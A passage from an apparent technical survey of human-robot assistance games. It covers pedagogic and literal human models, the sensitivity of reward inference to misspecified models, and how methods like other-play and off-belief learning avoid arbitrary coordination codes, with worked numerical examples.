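Teaching helps little if the human is too erratic to do it. The humans here are also simulated, using the same formula that the robot assumes, so the robot achieved the 97% with a correct model of its partner.

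The convergence theorems for single messages don't extend to this game, because the agents' updates do more than rescale rows and columns. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more than one equilibrium. For example, if the human can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object, using the blue button for red objects and the red button for blue ones works as well as matching them. They don't settle how a robot should choose between the pairings, though they suggest that people gravitate towards the more natural one.

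### Making the planning tractable

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown how to find an optimal pair of policies by treating the game as a planning problem for one agent. At each step, this agent chooses the robot's action and a rule that tells the human what to do for every possible θ. If the human has |A| actions and θ has |Θ| possible values, there are |A|^|Θ| such rules. Even six recipes and three actions give 729 rules.

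Malik and colleagues avoid listing these rules by assuming that the human has full information. She knows θ and the state of the world, and she also knows how the robot will respond to each of her actions. The planner works backwards from the end of the task, so when it considers a step, it already has the robot's plan for everything that follows. It can therefore calculate what each of her actions is worth for each θ, and keep only the best one:

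value of a robot plan = reward now + γ × (highest expected future value among the human's actions)

Here γ is the discount factor. This is a modified *Bellman update*, the standard step for calculating the value of a decision from the values of the decisions after it. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal, and that each step needs less time and memory by a factor of |A| to the power |Θ|. They timed both versions on a cooking game with two ingredients, where each agent can add either ingredient or do nothing:

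| Recipes | Options per step, before and after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 and 3 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 and 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 and 3 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 and 3 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With a third ingredient, the old method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The same change improves approximate planners. In a game with four ingredients and four recipes, it raised one planner's average success rate from 0.43 to 0.63 with the same number of samples. This kind of planning is still very hard in general, because the robot has to consider every belief it might come to hold.

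The update is "generalized" because the human doesn't have to be perfect. We can replace the highest value with an average of the values of her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. These probabilities only have to depend on the values in a way the robot knows. This covers the erratic humans that Fisac and colleagues model, and many other kinds.

Full information is a strong assumption because people usually know what they want but rarely know how a robot will respond to each action they might take. The planner also chooses both policies together, rather than modelling two agents who reason about each other, so it can choose signals that a real person wouldn't think of. In one solution, the human adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich, even though waiting doesn't help make one. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study and found some signs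 that people do teach robots through their actions, but they call this evidence very preliminary.

### Learners that adjust parameters

All of these methods need a list of hypotheses, whereas a neural network learns by adjusting numerical parameters a little after each example. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to such learners. In each round, the teacher sees a small batch of examples, usually 20, and picks the one she expects to move the learner closest to the right parameters. An ordinary learner takes a step that reduces its error on that example. A teacher-aware learner takes the same step, then adjusts its parameters toward values that would make a helpful teacher prefer this example to the others in the batch.

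The second step is

2βη² × (average gradient over the batch − gradient of the chosen example)

where η is the size of an ordinary step and a *gradient* is the direction in which the error on an example rises fastest. The average gives more weight to examples that the learner thinks a helpful teacher would pick, and β is how strongly it expects her to pick the best one. The learner moves in the direction that sets the chosen example apart from the rest.

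Suppose a learner predicts y = wx, starts at w = 0 and should reach w = 2. The batch has two examples, x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 0.5 with y = 1. If the error is half the squared difference and η is 0.1, the first example moves an ordinary learner to 0.2 and the second moves it to 0.05, so a helpful teacher picks the first. With β = 50, a teacher-aware learner then moves further, to 0.57.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the second step does no harm if the learner agrees that the chosen example was the most helpful, the example leads towards the target more directly than the runner-up, and β is large enough. Under further conditions, the teacher-aware learner converges no more slowly than an ordinary one, up to a small error. This does not guarantee faster learning. A large β also makes the second step very small, because a learner that was already sure what the teacher would pick learns nothing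 from the choice. In the example above, raising β from 50 to 500 shrinks the second step from 0.37 to 0.0008. In their experiments, Yuan and colleagues used the largest β that still left the learner some doubt.

Those experiments covered regression, image classification, simplifying equations and learning rewards from demonstrations on a grid, and the gains were large. The teacher-aware learner clearly beat an ordinary learner with the same teacher, even when it was shown only one of the examples the teacher had not chosen. It also learned from a teacher that always picked the least helpful example, provided that its model of the teacher included this behavior.

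The learner reasons about a teacher who reasons about an ordinary learner, and the recursion stops there. The results on fixed points therefore don't apply. Stopping there also avoids Sinkhorn scaling over a continuous range of parameters, which Yuan and colleagues consider infeasible.

In another experiment, each human participant taught both kinds of learner. Participants saw a five-by-five map of good, bad and neutral tiles, and in each round chose the most helpful of ten arrows showing which way to go. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better on all five maps, although it was designed for a machine teacher and learned less from people than from a machine.

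When the arrows came from a teacher who chose at random, the advantage disappeared. The example with two data points shows why. If a random teacher shows x = 0.5, an ordinary learner still moves slightly in the right direction, to 0.05. A teacher-aware learner assumes the teacher had a reason to avoid x = 1 and moves to −0.31, further from the truth than it started.

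## When the human and the robot reason to different depths

The teacher-aware learner mistook random choices for teaching. A robot can also make the opposite mistake and treat a person who is teaching as literal, meaning that she is only trying to do the task. Designers rarely know which kind of person a robot will meet, so Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is safer. They concluded that a designer who isn't sure should assume the person is literal.

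### A ranking of four pairs

H0 and H1 are the literal and the pedagogic human, R0 and R1 are the literal and the pragmatic robot, and U(H, R) is the payoff that a pair shares. The proof assumes that each robot is a *best response* to the human it expects, meaning that no other robot policy would earn more with her. The human only has to *improve*, meaning that H1 earns at least as much with R0 as H0 does. She can be biased or careless, as long as trying to teach doesn't leave her and the literal robot worse off.

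Three inequalities follow:

- U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to H1.
- U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 improves on H0 when the robot is literal.
- U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to H0.

Together they imply that U(H1, R0) is at least U(H0, R1), so underestimating the human's depth by one level is never worse than overestimating it by one. This holds in every common-payoff game, and the same argument works for any two neighbouring levels.

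In the version of the grass example that starts from route frequencies, suppose the payoff is the logarithm of the robot's belief in the truth. The robot's best response is then to report its Bayesian belief. As before, after a pavement walk, the literal robot gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed, and the pragmatic robot gives 1/5. If the grass is allowed, the literal human still takes the pavement 1/2 of the time, and the pedagogic human 1/4 of the time.

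| Average log score | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | −0.477 | −0.340 |
| Pragmatic robot | −0.514 | −0.313 |

The mismatched pair with a pedagogic person and a literal robot scores −0.340, and the one with a literal person and a pragmatic robot scores −0.514, as the theorem requires. Most of this gap comes from the person, but a designer chooses only the robot. With a literal robot, the score is 0.137 higher when the person teaches. The wrong robot lowers the score by only 0.037 with a literal person and 0.027 with a pedagogic one. The pragmatic robot is the better choice here if more than 57% of people teach.

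The theorem doesn't give this threshold for other games, but it does guarantee that the literal robot's worst-case score is at least as high as the pragmatic robot's. The literal robot's lower score is U(H0, R0), and the pragmatic robot's score with the same person, U(H0, R1), is never higher. A designer who wants to protect against the worst case should therefore choose the literal robot, while one who has good evidence that most people teach may prefer the pragmatic robot.

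### Where the premises fail

Suppose the robot is rewarded for correct guesses but samples its guess from its belief distribution, as the learner does in the Transmission Index.

| Transmission Index | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Pragmatic robot | 0.700 | 0.800 |

The last inequality now fails, since the pragmatic robot does better even with a literal person. Sampling is not a best response to this payoff, because after a pavement walk the robot should always guess "forbidden". The pragmatic robot guesses it more often because it is overconfident, which partly offsets the error of sampling. If both robots instead named the likelier hypothesis, they would make identical guesses and each score 0.75 with a literal person and 0.875 with a pedagogic one.

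The proof also doesn't cover a human who is two levels ahead of the robot. In the grass example, being that far ahead does no harm. If she responds to the pragmatic robot's beliefs, she takes the pavement only one time in six when the grass is allowed, and a literal robot's log score rises further, to −0.294.

But adding a third route, a detour by road, can change this. Suppose that when the grass is forbidden, a literal person takes the detour one time in five and the pavement the rest of the time. When the grass is allowed, she takes the pavement and the grass equally often. A literal robot that is rewarded for correct guesses interprets both the pavement and the detour as "forbidden". A pedagogic person then uses the pavement to convey "forbidden" and the grass to convey "allowed", and never takes the detour.

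Since the pragmatic robot never expects to see a detour, it can read one as "allowed" without lowering its expected score. If it does, a person one level deeper can take the detour to convey "allowed", and that robot will understand her. A literal robot will misread the detour every time, and the pair will score 0.5. If a literal person is instead paired with a robot that best-responds to the deepest person, and this robot still reads a walk on the grass as "allowed", the pair scores 0.65. Underestimating by two levels is the worse mistake here, even though every agent satisfies the premises.

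The premise that the robot best-responds to the actual person is the one most likely to fail in practice, because a designer can only compute the best response to a model of that person.

### What happened with real demonstrations

To test the ranking with people, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from an experiment that Mark Ho and colleagues published in 2016. Sixty people, recruited online, moved through grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. Every participant knew which colours were safe, and the robot had to infer this from the participant's route.

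In half of the conditions, participants were asked simply to do the task and earned points only for their own route. The other participants were told that another person would study their route and then play in a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as well. This made them more likely to visit several safe colours, and they sometimes looped over safe tiles they had already crossed.

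The literal human in the model is more likely to choose moves that are more valuable for reaching the goal efficiently. The pedagogic human also gets a bonus for moves that raise the literal robot's belief in the true reward function. Milli and Dragan took the settings for both from a follow-up study by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them to match what people did. Each robot guessed the reward function it considered most likely and was scored on the accuracy of this guess.

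As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot was with people who were. The theorem also predicts that the pragmatic robot will do better than the literal robot with people who are trying to teach, but surprisingly, it did slightly worse.

Milli and Dragan take this to imply that the robot should be literal whatever the person is doing. Among people who were teaching, the pragmatic robot didn't have the expected advantage, but the difference was not statistically significant, so this result doesn't establish that the literal robot is better. The participants also believed they were teaching another person, and no robot responded to them, so they couldn't adjust to how a robot read their routes.

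The pragmatic robot did come out ahead when it was paired with simulated humans who followed the pedagogic model. Its trouble with real people therefore had to come from differences between them and the model.

### How far a mixture of people explains the result

One possible difference is that some people who were asked to teach didn't. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each participant better. It was the literal model for 89.7% of the people playing only for themselves, but the pedagogic model for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. They then simulated a population that was 70% pedagogic and 30% literal. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

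They also tried a model in which each person switches between the two behaviours from move to move. The best single estimate was that people made half their moves pedagogically, and at that rate the pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate. But the estimates varied widely between individuals and tended to fall into two groups. Simulating people with their individual rates again brought the robot's accuracy down to 90%, so a robot that is right about the average person can still do poorly with a varied population.

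Even a mixture with 1% of one behaviour and 99% of the other fitted the demonstrations far better than either pure model. This is probably because a pure model assigns almost no probability to some of the moves people made, and a few such moves can ruin its fit to a whole route.

Milli and Dragan acknowledge that mixtures explain only part of the result. Even after a drop of ten points, the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers couldn't identify, and the literal robot coped better with these. They consider this a stronger reason to prefer the literal robot than its tolerance of mixtures. But because the cause is unknown, it is hard to tell whether the literal robot would also do better in another task.

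### Why a better model of people can give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried giving the pragmatic robot the mixture model, which fits people much better, but this did not improve the robot's accuracy with the real teachers.

They explain how this can happen by distinguishing two measures of a model. Its *predictive likelihood* is the probability it gives to people's behaviour when we know what they want. Its *inferential likelihood* is the probability it gives to what they want when we apply Bayes' rule to their behaviour. A robot needs high inferential likelihood, but researchers usually fit models for predictive likelihood.

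Their example has two possible rewards, three possible demonstrations and nine observations. The last two columns give the probability of the demonstration under each model when that reward is the true one.

| Reward and demonstration | Times observed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1, demonstration 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Reward 1, demonstration 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Reward 2, demonstration 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
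| Reward 2, demonstration 3 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, and its predictive likelihood is four times that of Model 2. However, demonstrations 1 and 3 each identify the reward with certainty under both models, so only the three cases of demonstration 2 affect the inference. With even priors, Model 1 treats these as a coin toss, for an inferential likelihood of (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 favours reward 2 by two to one and is right in two cases out of three, which gives (1/3) × (2/3)² = 0.148. (The published proof has an exponent of 3 in place of the 2, which would reverse the conclusion.)

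The example relies on a wrong prior. Reward 2 accounts for six of the nine observations, but the robot assigns the two rewards equal prior probability. If its prior were 1/3 for Reward 1 and 2/3 for Reward 2, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 would score 0.128. In general, no model can score higher on average than the true one if the prior is also correct.

But all real models are imperfect, so the two measures can disagree even when the prior is right. Suppose a robot knows exactly how often people walk on permitted grass, but wrongly believes that they nearly always keep to the left side of the pavement. It will predict their routes badly and still draw the right conclusion about whether they may walk on the grass. A second robot that knows which side people prefer, but is wrong about how often they use the grass, could predict their routes better than the first and be worse at inferring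 whether the grass is permitted.

Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models for inferential likelihood directly, though they note that this is harder to compute because every candidate reward enters the denominator of Bayes' rule.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a small error in the robot's model of the human does not, in general, guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. They prove that when actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible human who differs from the model by as little as we like in every situation, yet for whom the squared error in the robot's estimate is more than half of the largest that the range of possible rewards allows. The construction changes the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, so it is unlikely to describe a real person.

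Their positive result assumes that the log probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, for both the real human and the model. Roughly, this means that an action which has begun to lose appeal as a parameter rises can't become more appealing again later. Under this assumption,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average relative entropy between human and model

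where c measures how strongly concave the functions are. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption, but in their experiments small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward, including with real human demonstrations.

They conclude that better models will steadily improve the inferred rewards. The theorem shows only that the upper limit on the error falls. The error can still rise while staying below that limit, so the result is compatible with the nine observations above.

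The type of error also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a robot that knew how its simulated humans were irrational with one that always assumed their choices were noisy but unbiased. Assuming the wrong model hurt inference much more than the irrationality itself did. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about which options a person could have chosen. In the most extreme case, such a robot mistakes the best available feedback for the worst and moves towards the opposite of what the person wants. Other errors do much less damage, so the paper recommends deliberately erring in the safer direction. Milli and Dragan's advice about depth follows the same reasoning.

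### Why deeper reasoning can also look more robust

This need not conflict with the simulations by Wang and colleagues, in which unlimited reasoning was more robust. Those simulations disturbed one agent's copy of M and kept the depths equal, whereas Milli and Dragan's theorem keeps M the same and changes one agent's depth. A robot could easily be robust to the first kind of error and fragile to the second.

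The two studies also score agents differently, and in the grass example this matters a great deal. Pair a literal person with robots of increasing depth:

| Rounds of reasoning by the robot | Belief in "allowed" after a pavement walk | Transmission Index | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.667 | −0.477 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 0.700 | −0.514 |
| 2 | 1/7 | 0.714 | −0.564 |
| 10 | 1/23 | 0.739 | −0.806 |
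| Unlimited | 0 | 0.750 | −∞ |

Every extra round improves the robot's score on the index, which Wang and colleagues use, but worsens its log score. The robot that reasons to the limit gets an infinitely bad log score because it rules out something true. The index doesn't measure this overconfidence, since a robot that gives the truth a probability of zero loses no more than one that guesses wrong. For a robot that will act on its conclusions, the choice between these scores depends on whether it can recover from a mistake. If a person is available to correct the robot later, she can do so when it gives the truth a probability of 1/23, but not when it gives it zero.

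### Does a pragmatic robot give the person more control?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, answer the objection that pragmatic robots are too sensitive to assumptions about the human. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does, and so gives her more control over the result, whether or not its model of her is accurate.

In the example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. Once two blocks are in place, the wide shape needs two more at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

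Suppose she wants the wide shape and the robot thinks this has a 10% chance. She places her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone building the tall shape would start at the side half the time, so its belief in the wide shape rises only to 18%, and it puts its block on top. If she had started on top, it would have put its block at the side, so they build the tall shape whatever she does. In general, one block at the side raises the robot's belief from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes she is. If b is below 1/3, the updated belief stays below one half.

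A pragmatic robot expects the human to start at the side if she wants the wide shape and on top if she wants the tall one. She can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed beforehand, and signalling doesn't reduce her reward because the order of the blocks doesn't matter. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in every game where each goal has its own best signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward.

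But a literal person who wants the tall shape also starts at the side half the time, and a fully confident pragmatic robot then builds the wrong thing. We can compute the average reward for each pair from the payoffs in their example:

| How often people want the wide shape | Literal robot, either person | Pragmatic robot, literal person | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as the robot believes | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2 |
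| 30%, as the robot believes | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 50%, though the robot believes 10% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2 |

In the first row, the pragmatic robot is worth the risk only if more than 78% of people teach. In the second, 14% is enough. In the third, the pragmatic robot does better even with people who don't teach, because the literal robot is no longer a best response when its prior is wrong. So the argument for control is strong when a robot is likely to start out confident and mistaken, but weak when the robot's expectations are accurate and people act without thinking about it.

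The person can also have very little reason to signal. In the model, she prefers the informative block because she thinks a literal robot occasionally responds at random, and choosing that block slightly shifts the odds in her favor. With a starting belief of 10% and a fairly reliable literal robot (a reliability β of 5, on the scale that Fisac and colleagues used), the informative block is worth about 0.004 points more to her than the other. The theorem assumes she is rational enough to act on any difference, however small. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method on simulated humans, so whether people would follow the signal is still unknown. They might do so for another reason, such as finding it the natural way to start.

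### Choosing a robot when the depth is unknown

A robot could try to estimate each person's depth. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that do this, built from a large language model. The paper counts each response as a level, so two agents are well matched when their depths differ by one, as they do for a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic human.

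In one game, two agents score only if they choose different options. Over 15 rounds in which each agent remembered only its partner's last move, pairs whose reasoning depths were one level apart earned the maximum of 75 points, while pairs at equal depths or two levels apart earned nothing. In a cooking game with a limit of 100 steps, pairs one level apart took 44 to 51 steps on average to deliver a soup, compared with 84 to 100 for the others.

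The adaptive agent simulates three partners, at depths 0, 1 and 2, and counts how often each one fails to predict the real partner's action. One version always uses the depth with the fewest errors. The other, called Hedge, picks a depth at random, with higher probability for depths with fewer errors. Both did nearly as well as a perfectly matched agent when the partner's depth was fixed. When two adaptive agents were paired in the choice game, the first version scored zero because the agents kept failing to adapt to each other, while Hedge pairs averaged 64 to 68 points. A robot that commits to its best guess could have the same problem if people adjust to it while it adjusts to them.

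Mu and colleagues also found that depth mattered less when the agents had three options and behaved more randomly. Their agents knew the payoffs, so a wrong prediction was evidence about the partner's depth. A robot learning a reward function lacks this advantage. If it doesn't know the rule about the grass, someone walking on the pavement could be a literal person who is allowed on the grass or a pedagogic person who isn't.

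The robot could estimate her depth in a park where it already knows that the grass is allowed. A pedagogic person walks on the grass there more often than a literal one, but the robot would still need around 20 walks to favour the right answer by twenty to one. She would also have to believe that the robot didn't know the rule, since otherwise she would have nothing to teach. Her depth may also change with the task, as the experiments on human teachers showed.

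A robot that hedges over depths doesn't need such a test. In the grass example, a robot that assumes half of all people are literal scores −0.484 with a literal person and −0.322 with a pedagogic one. It loses less than 0.01 in either case, compared with up to 0.037 for a robot that commits to the wrong depth. Hedging protects the robot only if its mixture includes the kind of person it faces. In Milli and Dragan's data the mixture didn't help, which suggests that the participants were doing something the mixture didn't include.

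Milli and Dragan propose changing the human's side of the problem by building robots that are easier to teach. Simpler robots might be easier to teach because people can better predict what the robots will conclude. The grass scores support the idea, since a person who starts teaching a literal robot raises its score by 0.137, five times as much as the robot can then add by becoming pragmatic.

Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) tried a version of this in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*. Their robot learns how to arrange a table from pairs of arrangements, of which the teacher prefers one. It takes each pair at face value, without reasoning about why the teacher chose it. But when the robot communicates, it does reason about the teacher. Like the card-sorting learner of Callaghan and colleagues, it corrects the teacher's beliefs about what it knows, which may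 be out of date because someone else has taught the robot in the meantime. It corrects them by showing the teacher a pair of arrangements of its own.

In simulations with four teachers who took turns, uninformed teachers needed about 1.1 rounds for each feature of the reward, teachers who received these corrections needed 0.95, and teachers who always knew the robot's exact beliefs needed 0.8. In a study with 101 people, the corrections left the robot's final beliefs closer to the truth than either silence or a plain summary of what it believed, though the effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations). On a measure of what participants' own teaching contributed, the corrections were better than silence but not significantly better than the summary. The study didn't vary how deeply people reasoned, so it supports keeping teachers informed but doesn't show that this solves the problem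 of unknown depth.

A designer can also train people to match the robot's model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of behaviour and a system learns a reward function from their choices. The researchers tried showing people the quantities the model assumes they care about, teaching them to follow the model, and rewording the question. Showing people the quantities requires already knowing the reward function, so it is only a proof of concept. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some combinations of model and setting. Training is practical for people who are paid to compare examples, but less so for someone crossing a park who may not know that a robot is watching.

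## Arbitrary codes that no human would use

A person can adapt to a robot's model of her only if she can find out what that model is. Some pairs of policies achieve the highest possible score with a code that an outsider could not guess.

The philosopher David Lewis analysed codes like this in *Convention* (1969). In his signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both players gain if the action suits the state. One of his examples is the sexton who hangs one lantern in a church tower if the enemy is coming by land and two if by sea. Two for land and one for sea would have worked just as well. Every one-to-one code is an equilibrium, because a player who abandoned it alone would cause mistakes. All of these codes have the same payoffs, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer one. Lewis thought that people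 settle on a code by agreement, by precedent or because it stands out.

Suppose a person walks home past two trees. She can pass each tree on the left or the right, and both ways are equally long. A robot watches her and then fetches a coat, a hat, an umbrella or a bag, and the pair earns a point if it is the thing she wants. Her two free moves allow four different walks, one for each item, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 perfect codes. If she uses one of them and the robot uses another, drawn at random from the 24, they may agree about some items by luck:

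| Items on which the codes agree | Number of codes | How often the robot is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | Never |
| One | 8 | 1/4 |
| Two | 6 | 1/2 |
| All four | 1 | Always |

The robot is right a quarter of the time on average, which is no better than guessing. In nine cases out of 24, it never brings the right thing.

### How these codes get into assistance games

The walk past the trees is a small assistance game, and an optimal pair of policies can use any of the 24 codes. Her walk affects the reward only through what the robot does next, so the game's definition doesn't favor a code that a person would find natural.

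Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their optimal pair has to "coordinate perfectly before H observes θ", where H is the human, and they call programming both actors "clearly infeasible in reality". They add in a footnote that a coordination problem arises "if there are multiple optimal policy pairs; we defer this issue to future work". They never mention arbitrary codes, but a designer who could program both actors could also program them to use the same arbitrary code.

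Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, warn that agents that assume their partner is optimal or similar to themselves can converge to protocols that "fail to understand and be understood by humans". Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, attribute the difficulty to "the lack of a shared frame of reference or common language". Optimal planners do find such signals in the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, where waiting means "sandwich".

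### Starting from what people would do anyway

A teacher and learner who reason recursively from literal behaviour can settle on a code without agreeing on it beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the result to a *Schelling focal point*, a solution people tend to choose because it stands out, such as noon as a time to meet. In their model, the code stands out because of what a person would do if she were working alone.

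In their block game, this choice is easy. Under the reversed code, she would have to ask for the wide shape by putting a block on top, where it doesn't belong, and the pair would score 0 instead of 2. The choice is harder when moves are free. A literal person passes the trees on either side regardless of what she wants, so every entry of M for the walks is 1/4. The columns are identical, as with the kettle, so deeper reasoning doesn't help. Starting from a literal person therefore excludes all 24 codes, but the pair also loses the perfect score that an agreed code would have earned.

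This protection fails if M is only nearly symmetric and the robot is greedy. Suppose the designer estimates M by recording 100 walks for each item. Each of the four walks should occur about 25 times per item, but chance will typically move a count by about four. At λ = 40, the greediest setting in the simulations of Wang and colleagues, a count of 29 gets about 380 times the weight of a count of 25. The robot will usually become nearly certain of one of the 24 codes, and which one depends on chance variation in the sample. It still brings the right item only a quarter of the time, but it is now confident, so it has no reason to ask.

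Assuming a fully rational human, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do, doesn't solve this. She would follow the same accidental code if she knew the robot's table, but a different one if she had estimated her own table from other walks.

The designer may also be wrong about what literal behaviour looks like. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models of how people build houses in a version of Minecraft. One approximates the usual formula for a literal human, in which actions that earn more reward are more likely. Its cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts people's actions, was 12.2, compared with 1.9 for a model that imitated recorded players. Choosing at random from the game's roughly 20,000 actions would score about 9.9, if the figures use natural logarithms. The reward-based model also finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while people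 finished 42%. Reasoning that starts from such a model would lead to a code that suits the model better than it suits people.

### Forbidding codes that depend on labels

Much of the research on arbitrary codes uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They build one stack in each of five colours, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can spend a token to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game.

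Agents usually learn Hanabi by *self-play*, training with copies of themselves. They reach very high scores this way, partly by inventing codes. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint about blue cards means that the partner should play the first card from the left. Another pair might use red for the same purpose, so agents from different pairs would mislead each other.

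*Other-play* prevents this by changing the training partner. In each game, it relabels the colours at random for one of the two players. There are 120 ways to relabel five colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains, and the rules of the game are the same under all of them. An agent that hints "blue" to mean "play your first card" finds that its partner often receives the hint as "red" or "green". It therefore learns a policy that maximises

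average over all relabellings φ of U(agent, partner relabelled by φ)

where U is the pair's score. To see the effect, suppose that the person walking past the trees can also point at the item she wants, and that pointing takes effort worth 0.1 points.

| How she signals | Score with the partner she trained with | Average score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| A code based on the trees | 1 | 0.25 |
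| Pointing at the item | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Self-play favours the trees. Other-play favours pointing, but only if the relabelling moves each gesture along with its item, so that pointing at the coat becomes pointing at the hat when the coat becomes the hat. If gestures and items were relabelled independently at random, pointing would convey nothing. The designer therefore has to specify which signals belong with which meanings. This pairing is much of what M specifies in cooperative inference.

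Some arbitrary codes also stay the same when items are relabelled. With two items, someone could point at the one she doesn't want, and swapping the items' names wouldn't change that code. In Hanabi, two agents could agree that any hint about colour means "play your newest card" and any hint about number means "discard it". This convention works under all 120 relabellings of the colours, but a stranger wouldn't know it.

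*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that other-play made agents better at playing Hanabi with unfamiliar partners, artificial and human. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026), which reviews this work, notes that agents trained by other-play scored higher with people than self-play agents did. The 2020 paper does not claim that the method is a "silver bullet", and it assumes that the designer already knows the symmetries.

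Finding symmetries automatically is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a way to learn them instead, including some that go beyond relabelling. Agents trained with 11 learned symmetries averaged 23.6 out of 25 in Hanabi when they played with transformed copies of themselves. Agents can therefore avoid these codes without losing many points, but this score doesn't measure how well they would play with people.

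### Treating the partner's past moves as random

*Off-belief learning* removes arbitrary codes by having an agent interpret its partner's earlier actions as if they came from a fixed base policy, while expecting the partner to play well from now on. At level 1, the base policy chooses actions at random. Each higher level uses the policy from the level below as its base policy.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, which doesn't affect the score, or remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which loses 5 points. She can also end the game, which earns 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5.

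Agents trained by self-play used the light. Half took "on" to mean a dog and half a cat, so with unfamiliar partners they earned 10 points about half the time and lost 10 the rest, for an average close to 0. A level-1 Bob who believes Alice set the light at random learns nothing from it, so he declines to guess. Alice's best option is then to remove the barrier, which earns them 10 − 5 = 5 points with any partner trained in the same way.

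Ordinary level-k reasoning can miss this solution, even if it starts from random players. Suppose Bob responds to a random Alice and so ignores the light. The next Alice removes the barrier every time. The next Bob never has to interpret the light, so any interpretation is equally good for him. If he happens to read "on" as a cat and "off" as a dog, the Alice after him will use the light and earn 10, and the pair will have an arbitrary code. *Off-Belief Learning* reports that agents trained by a rival method did settle on such codes at higher levels, without first learning to remove the barrier. A little randomness at every level would prevent this, because each Bob would still sometimes see the light and find that it was unrelated to the pet.

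Despite this risk, Cui, Hu and colleagues made level-k training work by training all the levels at the same time (*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, 2022). They report competitive results with unfamiliar partners, including a bot designed to play like a person. Training the levels together may help because an agent that is still learning makes more varied moves, so the level above it has to learn to respond to signals that a fully trained partner would never send.

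Fukushima and colleagues tested the published off-belief agents over thousands of games of Hanabi. Level-1 agents made mistakes on 6.3% of their plays with copies of themselves and 6.5% with level-1 agents from separate training runs, so almost nothing they had learned depended on a particular partner. Agents at levels 2 to 5 made mistakes on only 2% to 3% of their plays, but their partners in those games were copies of themselves.

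A random base policy is less useful in an assistance game. In the pet game, removing the barrier reveals the animal even if Alice did it by accident, and in Hanabi the rules force every hint to be true. But neither mechanism can reveal what a person wants. A person who acted at random would point at the coat equally often whatever she wanted, so a level-1 robot would learn nothing from her pointing. The base policy has to model a person whose actions depend on her goals, so the designer again has to choose a literal human and a matrix M.

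### Training with a model of real people

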